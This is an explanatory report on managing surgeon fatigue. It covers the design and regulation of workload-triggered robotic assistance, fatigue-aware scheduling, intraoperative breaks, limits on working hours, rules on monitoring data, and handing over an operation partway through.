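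These experiments do not support a general rule about whether the person or the system should decide. Making repeated choices can tire people, but they often do well when they have a say. A surgeon could still have a say, and tire less, by making most of the choices before the operation, when there is time to think.

### A design for the suction arm

Before the first cut, the surgeon would choose how each kind of help starts. With conservative settings, an enlarged picture might appear automatically on a second monitor, and suction in an open part of the cavity could start unless the surgeon refused it. The robot would hold tissue, change the motion scaling or work beside a major vessel only on request. The surgeon would also mark areas that the arm must not enter, and could switch off automatic starts.

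Other fields already divide control between people and machines according to the risk. Inagaki describes how a US committee on air traffic control recommended extensive automation for gathering and analyzing information but wanted human controllers to make most decisions. In one mode of the Aegis naval defense system, the operator controls everything. In another, the system prepares a weapon but a person must press the fire button. In a third, the system acts alone because a person may not have time to act.

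When the workload trigger fired, the system would show the arm's planned path and start a five-second countdown. The surgeon could refuse with a pedal or by taking hold of the suction control. Otherwise, the arm would move in slowly, but only during a safe pause, such as when no needle was in the tissue. If no pause came, the system would go back to suggesting and waiting. This would delay help during some bleeds, but the surgeon could still call the arm at once with the pedal.

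The display would have to show what the arm is suctioning, as well as that suction is on. Inagaki gives the example of a driver using automatic cruise control when another car cuts in ahead. The driver may brake too late if they believe the system has detected the new car when it is still following the old one. Inagaki recommends that designers list each combination of what the system is doing and what the person thinks it is doing, then work out which ones could cause an accident. With two pools of blood in view, a surgeon might ignore the more dangerous one, believing that the arm was about to clear it. An outline around the arm's current target would make that mistake less likely.

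Workload estimates are also too slow to steer an instrument. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, note that robot control systems typically update 100 to 1,000 times a second, while the workload classifiers need many seconds of data. The estimate could help decide whether the arm is available, but the camera and the arm's position sensors would have to guide its movement.

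If the workload signal failed, the system would mark the estimate as unknown and start no new action. An arm that was already suctioning would finish clearing the pool or wait for the surgeon, who would still have the pedal. An arm holding tissue would keep holding it until someone took over. Detecting the failure takes care. Aygun and colleagues discard pupil sizes below 0.8 or above 10 millimeters as implausible and fill the gaps with a straight line between valid readings. That is reasonable for a blink, but if a surgical system filled a long gap this way, it would produce a believable workload score from a disconnected sensor.

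Parts of this design have precedents in surgery, though none of them used a workload trigger.

| Feature | Closest precedent in surgery |
|---|---|
| Limits agreed beforehand | Clinical use: the Mako arm resists at the edge of the planned cut |
| Low-risk functions only | Patients: automatic framing of the camera picture, with the original on another monitor |
| Changes at safe pauses | Live rabbits: the surgeon handed over one phase at a time |
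| Visible current mode | Clinical use: da Vinci icons mark clutched controls, but the surgeon makes that change |
| Immediate override | Live rabbits: the surgeon could take back control at any moment |
| Separate on and off thresholds | No known test |
| Safe response to a lost workload signal | No known test |

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

Engineers commonly prevent the repeated switching described earlier by using two thresholds instead of one. The arm could start when the workload score rose above 0.65 and stop only when it fell below 0.50. In the earlier example, the arm would start at a score of 0.75. Its help would lower the score to 0.55, still above 0.50, so the arm would keep working until the step became easier.

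However, the gap between the thresholds has to be large enough. Suppose that help always lowers the score by 0.20, but the steps differ in difficulty.

| Score without help | Score with help | One threshold (0.65) | On at 0.65, off at 0.50 | On at 0.65, off at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | Keeps switching | Stays on | Stays on |
| 0.68 | 0.48 | Keeps switching | Keeps switching | Stays on |
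| 0.60 | 0.40 | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |

With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.50, the arm still switches repeatedly whenever the score without help is between 0.65 and 0.70. The arm starts because the score is above 0.65, and its help then pushes the score below 0.50. To prevent this, the gap must be at least as large as the effect of the help:

starting threshold − stopping threshold ≥ drop in score caused by the help

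An engineer would need to measure that drop, which probably differs between surgeons. The Purdue results were consistent with an average drop of up to about 0.14. A gap of 0.15 would just cover that but leave almost no room for random variation or for surgeons whose scores fell further. A wider gap makes switching less frequent but keeps the arm in the field after the surgeon no longer needs it.

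A minimum running time would help reduce switching caused by random variation. Inagaki describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) in which a task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the shortest cycles disrupted performance. In the EEG experiment by Bailey and colleagues, periods of automatic tracking averaged only about ten seconds. Such rapid switching might be one reason the EEG trigger did not improve performance.

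For suction, the natural minimum time is however long it takes to clear one pool of fluid. The arm would finish that pool, then check the workload score before moving to another. The surgeon's override would take effect regardless of the thresholds and the minimum time.

### Why a stop button is not enough

A stop button lets the surgeon halt the arm, but surgeon authority also includes the power to start it, refuse it in advance and keep it out of part of the abdomen. The button also works only after the surgeon has noticed a problem. If an arm moves at five centimeters a second and the surgeon takes one second to notice and press the button, the arm has already traveled five centimeters. Limiting its speed to one centimeter a second would reduce that distance to one centimeter, which would protect the patient more than a larger button would.

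A person can have a way to cancel automation and still lose control, as happened in the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, which Inagaki recounts. The pilot had unintentionally set the autopilot to abort the landing and climb. He then decided to land and pushed the aircraft downward. He knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. The autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb, so the pilot pushed harder.

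In the suction design, the automatic movement would stop whenever the surgeon moved the suction control, so the surgeon would not have to remember a special sequence or find the right button. The arm would also stay under manual control until the surgeon released it, because a high workload score could otherwise restart the automatic movement seconds later.

Even a perfect override works only if the surgeon is watching. Inagaki notes that when a computer has the authority to start automation, people may have to monitor it constantly in case it fails, on top of their original work. A surgeon who has to make sure throughout the operation that the suction arm doesn't interfere with the needle is formally in control but may get little help from the arm. Researchers should therefore measure how much attention supervision takes, as well as how quickly surgeons can stop the arm.

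### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system, override it and stop it safely. Article 14 does not prescribe any of the four arrangements. A system that acts first and reports afterward would be the hardest to reconcile with the requirement that people can decide against using it, unless the surgeon could disable it beforehand.

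As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set August 2, 2028 as the date when the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices begin to apply. Under the original schedule, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. Robots already on the market before the new date will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Adding a workload trigger to an older robot in 2029 could therefore bring it under Article 14.

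Whether the workload trigger counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that the high-risk category includes AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. The July amendment's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health. Calling the trigger "user assistance" would therefore not exempt it if a fault could drive a robotic arm into an artery. The case for exemption would be stronger for software that only enlarged a picture on a second monitor, unless that software counted as a medical device itself.

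The rules may change again before 2028. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because product law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal to simplify the medical device rules (European Parliament, 2025) goes further. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the proposal would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would instead have to write such requirements into the device rules.

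The July amendment made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written after the political agreement in May, interpreted this as confirming that the high-risk rules cover AI-enabled devices. Gilbert, an expert whom Medical Device Network interviewed about the separate proposal, considers Article 14's requirements necessary for medical devices and warns against a long hiatus.

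### US device rules and technical standards

The U.S. FDA already influences how much a surgical robot may do by itself. Yip and Das wrote in 2017 that the da Vinci was technically able to move autonomously but was not approved to do so. They also saw little technical reason for a surgeon to hold the Mako robot's cutting tool, and attributed this practice mainly to the approval process and to judgments about how much of the operation it was safe to let a computer do.

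A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a cleared device. Letting a workload score start an arm that previously moved only under the surgeon's control would very probably be such a change. The FDA can also approve a plan in advance for certain later modifications, which might include retraining the classifier on data from more surgeons. The manufacturer would not need such a plan for the robot to switch its help on or off during an operation, because a fixed switching rule would be part of the design the FDA originally reviewed.

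International standards cover parts of the problem. IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotic surgical equipment. IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that adjust themselves to a patient's body, such as a pump that changes a drug dose as blood pressure changes. The second standard is a useful but inexact comparison, because an adaptive surgical robot would respond to the surgeon's body while acting on the patient's. Engineers have to consider what happens in both kinds of device when a sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading.

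### Liability when the assistance changes itself

If an automatic suction arm tore a vessel, the patient might claim that the surgeon supervised it carelessly, that the hospital trained the team badly, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. Battaglia and colleagues ask whether the surgeon, the hospital, the robot or its engineer should be responsible for an autonomous robot's errors, but do not answer. They also found no studies of how surgical autonomy affects patients' outcomes, so courts and hospitals have little evidence about what counts as safe performance.

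Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who formally had full authority but too little time to use it. This concern applies to the "acts unless refused" arrangement. If a surgeon says nothing during a five-second countdown, a manufacturer might call the silence consent, but a surgeon closing a bleeding artery may not have seen the message. Limits agreed before the operation would be better evidence of what the surgeon accepted, but they would not show that the surgeon had accepted a faulty sensor or an arm that strayed outside the agreed area.

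The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make some claims against manufacturers easier. It explicitly treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but they will generally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can ease that burden in exceptionally complex technical cases, which might include a dispute about a brain-wave classifier.

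Resolving any such dispute would require a record detailed enough to distinguish a malfunction from improper use. An adaptive robot could record the workload score, the quality of the sensor signal, the message on the display, the surgeon's response and each movement of the arm, all timed by the same clock. Investigators could then tell whether the arm had moved before the surgeon had a realistic chance to refuse.

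## How can schedules and breaks reduce fatigue without taking decisions from surgeons?

A hospital usually knows days ahead which surgeon will be on call on Tuesday night and which has a long operation on Wednesday morning, so it can prevent some fatigue by changing the schedule, without putting a sensor on the surgeon. Breaks can help with tiredness that builds up during an operation, and they also need little technology. With either measure, the hospital still has to decide who may overrule a surgeon who wants to carry on.

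### What a fatigue-aware schedule would calculate

A schedule that accounts for fatigue would use at least four facts. The surgeon's hours awake and recent nights on call indicate how tired they are likely to be at the start of the operation. Its planned duration indicates how tired they will be by the end, and its urgency limits how long the patient can wait.

Hours awake can mislead, because a short sleep resets the count. A surgeon who slept only from 4:30 to 6:30 a.m. has been awake for just 90 minutes at 8 a.m. Sleep researchers get around this by estimating sleep pressure, the body's accumulated need for sleep. In the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982, sleep pressure rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep, while the body clock separately changes alertness over the day. On a scale from 0 to 1, with commonly used constants, sleep pressure follows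 two formulas:

after *t* hours awake: 1 − (1 − starting pressure) × e^(−*t*/18.2)

after *t* hours asleep: starting pressure × e^(−*t*/4.2)

Suppose a surgeon gets up at 6:30 on Tuesday morning and goes to bed at 11 p.m. The hospital calls her in at 1 a.m. to repair a perforated bowel. She leaves the hospital at 4 a.m. and is asleep by 4:30. She is due to start a five-hour robotic removal of a cancerous bladder at 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

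| Plan for Wednesday | Sleep pressure at the start | Sleep pressure at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No call overnight, operate at 8 a.m. | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Called in, up at 6:30, operate at 8 a.m. | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Called in, up at 6:30, operate at 11 a.m. | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Called in, sleep until 9:30, operate at 11 a.m. | 0.22 | 0.41 |

For comparison, her score at bedtime after an ordinary day would be 0.64. A three-hour delay brings her close to normal if she sleeps through it, but makes her more tired if she spends it seeing patients on the ward, so someone else has to take over her morning work as well.

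The calculation assumes she falls asleep at once and slept well on the previous nights. It leaves out the body clock, grogginess after waking and differences between people. Nobody can convert a score of 0.52 into a risk of complications, so the model can rank the four plans but cannot show that any is unsafe.

Proposals for such tools are easier to find than tests of them. *A well-rested scalpel*, the 2025 commentary in favor of fatigue guidelines, recommends fatigue-monitoring tools and wearable devices but doesn't report a trial of either in surgery. It does cite a 2019 pilot in which Cumber and Greig applied a fatigue tool from industry to the work schedules of newly qualified doctors. Rating a schedule as tiring doesn't show whether the tool helps patients. To find out, researchers would have to introduce it in some surgical departments and not others, then compare complications, canceled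 operations and how much the surgeons slept.

### Whether to go ahead on Wednesday

The surgeon and the hospital have five choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed at 8 a.m. | She feels fit and a qualified colleague is nearby | She rebuilds the urinary tract at the end, when she is most tired |
| Delay to 11 a.m. | She can sleep, and staff can stay late | The patient fasts for longer and the operation may run into the evening |
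| Reorder the list | A colleague has a shorter case ready for the same room | Another patient has to be ready early |
| Add a colleague | A surgeon who knows the operation is free for the last two hours | The colleague's own patients wait |
| Reassign the case | A colleague does this operation regularly and the patient agrees | The patient loses the surgeon they know |

Reordering the day's operations is often the best way to delay a tired surgeon's case, because the room stays in use while she sleeps. Her patient loses little by giving up the first slot, since Dagnino and colleagues found that the first patients of the day did no better than later ones.

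Whether to postpone an operation because the surgeon is tired depends partly on how urgent it is. A planned cancer operation can normally wait until the afternoon, and usually for a few days. But if the next free slot is six weeks away, postponing could be riskier than going ahead with a tired surgeon. A bleeding patient cannot wait for the surgeon to sleep, so the choice is between the tired surgeon and whoever else can arrive in time.

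The surgeon should decide whether she is fit to operate and be able to withdraw without penalty. The anesthetist and nurses, who can see how she is working, should be able to raise a concern. An operating-room manager can tell her which slots and colleagues are available but is not qualified to declare her fit.

The patient decides whether to have the operation that day, wait, or accept another surgeon. Someone who has fasted, taken leave from work and traveled a long way may reasonably prefer a tired surgeon they trust to a rested stranger. The patient may also refuse the operation, but cannot make a surgeon operate if the surgeon feels unfit.

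*A well-rested scalpel* recommends telling patients when their surgeon is significantly short of sleep and, where appropriate, offering to reschedule. The offer helps little if it comes minutes before the anesthetic and without a new date. The patient will also want to know how much riskier the operation is. The surgeon can only say that large studies found no average difference in risk after night work, and that finding may not apply to a surgeon who has slept as little as she has.

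### Breaks during an operation

Engelmann, Schneider and colleagues (2011) reported the most detailed trial of breaks in real surgery in *Effects of intraoperative breaks on mental and somatic operator fatigue*. They randomized 51 complex keyhole operations on children at Hannover Medical School in Germany to be done either with regular breaks or continuously. In the break group, the surgeon stopped for five minutes after every 25 minutes of work, and the team let out the gas that holds the abdomen open. The seven surgeons gave saliva samples through a straw behind the mask, so the researchers could measure the stress hormone cortisol during the operation.

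| Measure | With breaks | Without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time, adjusted for complexity | 176 min | 180 min |
| Sudden "events" in all operations | 64 | 91 |
| Rise in self-rated fatigue | 15% | 28% |
| Cortisol from about an hour into the operation (total exposure) | 57.8 | 70.4 |

Surgeons also took a concentration test before and after operating. Their error rate on it rose about four times as much without breaks as with them, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Muscle strain was much lower with breaks.

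The researchers counted an event only when the surgeon's heart rate jumped while something difficult was happening, such as bleeding or an awkward knot. Breaks might have reduced the number of events by preventing jumps in heart rate, without reducing the number of difficulties, so the fall in events may not mean that patients benefited.

The cortisol result is weaker than the published summary suggests. Engelmann and colleagues report a 22 percent reduction with breaks, but their averages show an 18 percent reduction, because cortisol was 22 percent higher without breaks than with them. The published spreads, 29 and 37, are also large. If they are standard deviations across about 25 operations per group, an ordinary t-test would give a p-value near 0.2 instead of below 0.05. One surgeon performed nearly half the operations, so the results depend heavily on that surgeon's response.

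The breaks did not seem to lengthen surgery, but they could have added nearly their full length. A 176-minute operation on this schedule includes about 25 minutes of rest, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in operating time runs from 31 minutes shorter with breaks to 23 minutes longer. If the breaks added no time, the surgeons did about three hours of work in two and a half, perhaps because they worked faster when rested or used the breaks to plan the next step.

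Later trials had mixed results. *Impact of Intraoperative Ergonomic Microbreaks on Surgeons' Well‐Being and Performance* (Heierli, Grass and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten trials of breaks of up to five minutes, with 284 participants. Pain, discomfort or perceived workload improved in five of the eight trials that measured them. Accuracy after surgery improved in one of the three trials that measured it. In that trial, by Dorion and Darveau, surgeons who had paused for 20 seconds at a time to stretch cut more accurately along a star-shaped track afterward. None of the five trials that measured operating time found that operations took longer with breaks, although three of them compared operations that the researchers had not matched.

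Heierli and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high or serious for 16 of the 26 outcomes they assessed. Surgeons know whether they have had a break, which can influence how much pain they report. The trials also did not measure what happened to patients.

Neither simulator trial in the review showed an improvement with breaks. In *Intraoperative active and passive breaks during minimally invasive surgery*, muscle fatigue tended to be lower with breaks, but the difference could have been due to chance. A companion paper, *Influence of Intraoperative Active and Passive Breaks in Simulated Minimally Invasive Procedures*, examined discomfort, performance and workload in 21 surgeons. They worked for 90 minutes at a time, with either no breaks or two and a half minutes of rest or stretching after each half hour. Ninety minutes on a model may be too short and too comfortable for breaks to matter.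 A trial during real appendix removals, which are also short, found no benefit either.

Breaks make the most sense in long operations, where they probably reduce discomfort and may help concentration. Once no instrument is holding tissue under tension, a surgeon at a robot's console could pause by using the clutch to disengage the hand controls from the instruments. The bedside assistant also needs the break.

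Surgeons in two of the trials tended to forget their breaks and relied on the team to remind them. A nurse or a timer could give the reminder without measuring anyone's fatigue. *The Surgical Teams’ Perception of the Effects of a Routine Intraoperative Pause* argues that a pause has to start before fatigue is evident, which favors a timer over a sensor that detects tiredness. The surgeon would still choose when to pause, since a 25-minute reminder should not interrupt the closing of an artery.

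### The FIRST trial

Most formal limits on surgeons' hours apply to residents, doctors who are training as specialists. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the protocol for a trial of residents' hours, describes several countries' rules. New Zealand has limited residents to 72 hours a week since 1985. In 2000, the European Union extended its 48-hour weekly limit to doctors in training. In 2003, the body that accredits training programs in the United States limited residents to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to 24 hours in a single shift, plus four hours to hand over patients.

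The FIRST trial, published in 2016, tested whether American surgical programs could safely relax some of these rules. Researchers randomly assigned 117 programs either to keep the standard rules or to drop the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, the flexible rules essentially kept the 80-hour week. Death or serious complications affected 9.1 percent of patients under the flexible rules and 9.0 percent under the standard ones. Residents in the two groups were about equally satisfied with the overall quality of their education and with their well-being.

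The researchers took this as support for flexible hours, because longer shifts had not harmed patients. An accompanying editorial argued instead that there was no compelling reason to abandon the stricter rules, because they had not harmed patients either. Both arguments are consistent with the data. The choice between them depends on whether the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict hours or those who want to extend them.

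Hospitals can learn little about senior surgeons from this result. Residents operate under supervision, so a senior surgeon can catch a tired resident's mistake, but there may be nobody to catch the senior surgeon's. The trial also compared two sets of rules, not tired and rested doctors, and some programs may have rarely used their freedom. Both groups also had a weekly limit on hours. According to NEJM Journal Watch, American attending physicians, the fully qualified doctors in charge of patients, have no such restrictions, so a useful trial for them would compare a limit with no limit.

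### Rules and proposals for senior surgeons

Campaigns for legal limits in the United States have also focused on trainees. Public Citizen's *Petition to OSHA to Implement Work-Hour Regulations for All Resident Physicians* asks the federal workplace-safety agency to regulate residents' hours but does not cover senior surgeons.

The EU's Working Time Directive goes further. It entitles employed surgeons, including senior ones, to an average working week of no more than 48 hours and to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day. But there are large exceptions. Countries may let workers opt out of the weekly limit, hospitals may postpone the daily rest if they make up for it later, and the directive does not cover self-employed surgeons.

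In March, the American College of Surgeons (2026) published the first national framework of workplace standards for practicing American surgeons. The framework calls for limits on how often surgeons are on call and how intense that work is. It says hospitals should treat flexibility after a heavy period on call as a matter of patient safety, not as an optional benefit. The college describes its fatigue recommendations as qualitative, so they set no minimum hours of sleep. The framework is not law, but the college designed it for use in department policies and employment contracts, which could make parts of it binding.

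*A well-rested scalpel* proposes more specific rules. Surgeons would have at least 11 hours of rest between duties and a chance to sleep for at least six hours before a planned operation. Hospitals would limit consecutive night shifts, keep a list of backup surgeons, and postpone planned operations when a surgeon exceeded a fatigue threshold. The commentary suggests starting with pilot programs in busy hospitals. It also recommends "sleep banking", or sleeping longer before an expected bad night.

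Under these rules, the surgeon who left the hospital at 4 a.m. could not return until 3 p.m., and she had slept for only four hours in total. The hospital would have to postpone or reassign the bladder operation even if she felt well.

The evidence for the six-hour threshold is confused. *A well-rested scalpel* states that surgeons who sleep less than six hours are 2.7 times as likely to have complications during surgery. It also states that surgeons who are sleep-deprived despite at least six hours of rest have a 170 percent higher risk of adverse events. A 170 percent increase is 2.7 times the risk, so the commentary may have used one result twice. If both statements were true, six hours of rest would bring no obvious benefit, and the case for the threshold would be weaker.

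The commentary also acknowledges that limits on working hours can lead to more handoffs and less continuous care, with an uncertain effect on patients. When a surgeon reaches the limit and goes home, the surgeon who takes over may know less about the patient.

### How advice becomes an order

Surgeons can feel compelled to follow a fatigue score even when the rules let them overrule it. Suppose scheduling software marks a surgeon's name in red but allows her to operate. Nobody will question her if she stands down, but if she operates, her department head may want an explanation, and the patient's lawyer will want one if there is a complication. Most surgeons would soon learn to stand down when marked red. A manager with a full operating list could also cite a green score to pressure a surgeon into operating when she feels unfit.

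Emergency-medicine educators describe a similar problem with residents' hours in *ACGME Clinical and Educational Work Hour Standards*. Residents may stay late for a sick patient but must document the reason, and the educators argue that this extra work often punishes residents for doing the right thing. The educators also worry that close monitoring encourages a "clock punching" mentality. These are opinions rather than measured effects, but a hospital could easily repeat the mistake by requiring a written justification only from surgeons who ignore the score.

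Leaving decisions about schedules and breaks entirely to the surgeon is risky, because fatigue can impair the judgment needed to recognize it. *Self-reported surgeon health behaviours*, a survey, suggests that tired surgeons may overestimate their ability and continue to work. A surgeon may also continue to avoid disappointing the patient or burdening a colleague. A firm limit protects her from that pressure, since she does not have to admit weakness or ask for a favor. Surgeons do have some insight into their own state, though. In the Dresden trial, those who rated themselves very sleepy also pressed harder in one exercise.

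A firm limit on operating the day after night work would affect many patients, and its benefit is uncertain. At the rate in the large American study, a hospital with 10,000 daytime operations a year would have about 260 in which the surgeon had operated the night before. If operating after such a night raised the risk of a major complication by one percentage point, postponing all 260 would prevent two or three complications. If the true increase were close to zero, as the study's average suggests, postponing them would only cause delays and handoffs. A rule that applied only after the worst nights would have more benefit relative to the disruption, but researchers know least about those nights.

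Hospitals can avoid much of the conflict by setting firm scheduling limits. If a department never books a long planned operation for the morning after a surgeon's night on call, no one has to assess her fitness to operate at 7 a.m. or cancel surgery for a patient who has already fasted. Surgeons can help write the rule months in advance, when they are rested.

When a surgeon unexpectedly loses a night's sleep, someone still has to decide that day whether the surgeon should operate. One possible rule is that the surgeon's decision not to operate is always final, but going ahead with a planned case after very little sleep requires a second senior surgeon's agreement. Emergencies would be exempt. This rule would reduce the surgeon's authority less than a ban would, and it would leave the judgment with someone who understands the operation.

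### Who sees the data

Surgeons will not report poor sleep honestly, or wear a sensor willingly, if the results can damage their careers. The person who arranges the operating list needs to know only whether a surgeon is available. The surgeon could see the detailed data and choose whether to show them to an occupational-health doctor. The hospital could delete the data after a few weeks and promise never to discipline anyone for a fatigue score alone.

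The hospital could not honestly promise complete secrecy. After an injury, the patient has a legitimate interest in knowing whether the surgeon was exhausted, and a court may order the hospital to disclose any data it has kept. Surgeons should know this before they agree to collect the data.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets some of these conditions. It gives special protection to data on sleep, heartbeats or brain activity that reveal a surgeon's health. An employer needs a specific legal ground to use such data, such as occupational medicine under a duty of confidentiality. Consent is usually a weak ground at work, because a surgeon who fears losing operating time is not free to refuse. The hospital must also state its purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and give surgeons access to their own data. Large-scale or intrusive monitoring generally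 requires a formal risk assessment beforehand.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. This could include repeatedly removing a surgeon from operating lists, which would reduce her income or experience. Where the law allows such a decision, she generally has a right to have a human review it and to contest it. A manager who approves every red mark without looking at it would not provide real review.

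A surgeon who appeals before an 8 a.m. operation needs a senior colleague who can consider her appeal within minutes. Later she may need a slower process to correct a faulty reading or remove it from her file, run by someone other than the manager who acted on the reading.

### Fatigue and emotion under EU law

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the European Commission did not include this ban in its original 2021 proposal.

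Recital 18, which explains the Act's definitions, classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that detects drowsiness in surgeons and suggests a break should therefore also be outside the ban.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, treat stress differently. They interpret "emotion" broadly and state that employers may not monitor stress levels generally as a health or safety measure. They count heartbeats, eye movements and EEG as biometric data, so they cover most of the sensors researchers have tried on surgeons. They define a workplace broadly enough to include contractors, trainees and the self-employed. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has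 final authority to interpret the Act.

| System | Likely position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Software that estimates fatigue from shifts and reported sleep | Outside the ban |
| A sensor that detects drowsiness and suggests a break | Outside the ban |
| A wristband that scores surgeons' stress throughout the working week | Prohibited |
| A sensor that detects acute stress only while the surgeon operates, to prevent injury | Possibly within the safety exception |
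| An EEG cap that estimates mental workload and starts a suction arm | Unclear |

It is unclear whether inferring workload counts as emotion recognition, because mental effort is neither a typical emotion nor a physical state like pain. But under the guidelines, software that infers students' interest and attention does count, so a manufacturer could not safely assume that workload is exempt.

The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, which seems to include a patient's. The closest example in the guidelines is a worker who uses dangerous machines or chemicals. An employer may measure that worker's stress or lack of concentration if either creates a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess performance. Surgery resembles this case because a lapse can injure someone within seconds.

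But the European Commission wants the exception read narrowly. The employer has to show that the system is strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. A hospital might struggle to show this for stress-triggered suction, because a pedal or a camera that detects blood could start the same arm. The hospital would also have to consult workers or their representatives as employment law requires. Even a permitted emotion-recognition system counts as high-risk under the Act, and individual countries may adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

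Using such a system for training is easier to justify. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department or affect promotion. A surgeon might therefore use a stress sensor in a simulator to learn how she reacts to a crisis, as long as nobody uses the recording to decide whether she is allowed to operate.

Calling a product a fatigue monitor does not exempt it from the ban. Among the surgeons tested on 24-hour shifts, heart rate variability reflected how stressed they felt, not how tired. Software that reported "fatigue" from that signal might be inferring stress, so a hospital would need evidence of what the sensor detects to know whether it could legally use the software.

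## When can a tired surgeon safely hand over an operation?

A surgeon who tires during a long operation can pause, carry on, or let a colleague finish. The colleague is rested but has not seen the earlier part of the operation. Handing over is probably safest between two major steps, when nothing is bleeding and the colleague regularly does the same operation. This advice is based mostly on reasoning, because no published study appears to have tested how patients fare when a rested surgeon replaces a tired one partway through. The closest evidence comes from operations that surgeons planned to share and from handovers between anesthesiologists, which are common during surgery.

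### Operations with more than one surgeon

*"Single-Surgeon" versus "Dual-Surgeon" Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy and Pelvic Lymph-nodes Dissection* is the closest robotic study. At a hospital in Rome, one surgeon normally removed both the pelvic lymph nodes and the prostate. For 50 patients, two surgeons split these tasks and swapped roles with each new patient. The shared operations took a median of 174 minutes, compared with 194 for the last 50 operations by a single surgeon. Median blood loss was the same in both groups, and one patient in the shared group had a complication during surgery, compared with two in the single-surgeon group.

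The Rome surgeons suspected that alertness drops after the tense work on the lymph nodes, just as the prostate removal begins, but they did not measure alertness or fatigue. They may have been faster in the shared operations because these came later, when they had more practice. They argue that they were already too experienced for this to matter, but they say only that each had done more than 150 prostate removals, and they cite research in which surgeons needed about 300 before their operating times settled. The study is also too small to establish safety, since one complication in 50 operations is compatible with a true rate as high as 11 percent.

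This exchange was easier than most because the surgeons had planned it, had similar experience, and made it at a natural break between two parts of the operation.

Other two-surgeon teams work side by side. In *Two Surgeons Are Faster than One*, a study of 1,716 breast reductions, operations took 122 minutes with two surgeons and 142 with one, probably because the pair worked at the same time. Frenkel Rutenberg, Vitenberg and colleagues (2022) detected no such benefit from a second senior surgeon in 597 hip and knee replacements (*Single Surgeon versus Co-Surgeons in Primary Total Joint Arthroplasty*). Neither study shows what happens when one surgeon leaves.

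In overlapping surgery, the lead surgeon leaves to start the next operation while junior colleagues finish the less critical parts. According to Harvard Gazette's *Overlapping surgeries mostly safe* (2019), a large analysis found no greater risk for low-risk patients outside heart surgery, but slightly more complications and deaths among high-risk and heart patients. However, the lead surgeon leaves because of the schedule, and those who finish usually have less experience, so a rested surgeon of equal skill might do better.

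Some robots have a second console, which could make a transfer quicker. In 2009, Intuitive introduced one that lets two surgeons control the same robot (*Comparing Single and Dual Console Systems in the Robotic Surgical Training*). A supervisor at the second console can take control of the instruments immediately (*Simulation and Training in Robot-Assisted Urological Surgery*). Most research on these consoles concerns training. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* describes an experiment in which 40 medical students tied knots about as quickly with one console as with two. The review lists faster intervention by the trainer as a possible advantage of a dual console, but the experimenters did not measure it.

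### Evidence from anesthesia

The two most informative studies of anesthesia handoffs disagree. Jones and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, including 5,941 whose anesthesiologist handed over completely to another. In the HandiCAP trial (2022), researchers at 12 German centers randomly assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients to a complete handoff or none. Both teams counted patients who died, returned to the hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days.

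| | Ontario records | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Why the handoff happened | Ordinary practice | Random assignment |
| Bad outcome with a handoff | 35.9% (adjusted) | 30% |
| Bad outcome without one | 29.1% (adjusted) | 33% |
| Difference | 6.8 points higher | 2.5 points lower |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.5 to 9.1 points higher | 6.8 points lower to 1.9 higher |

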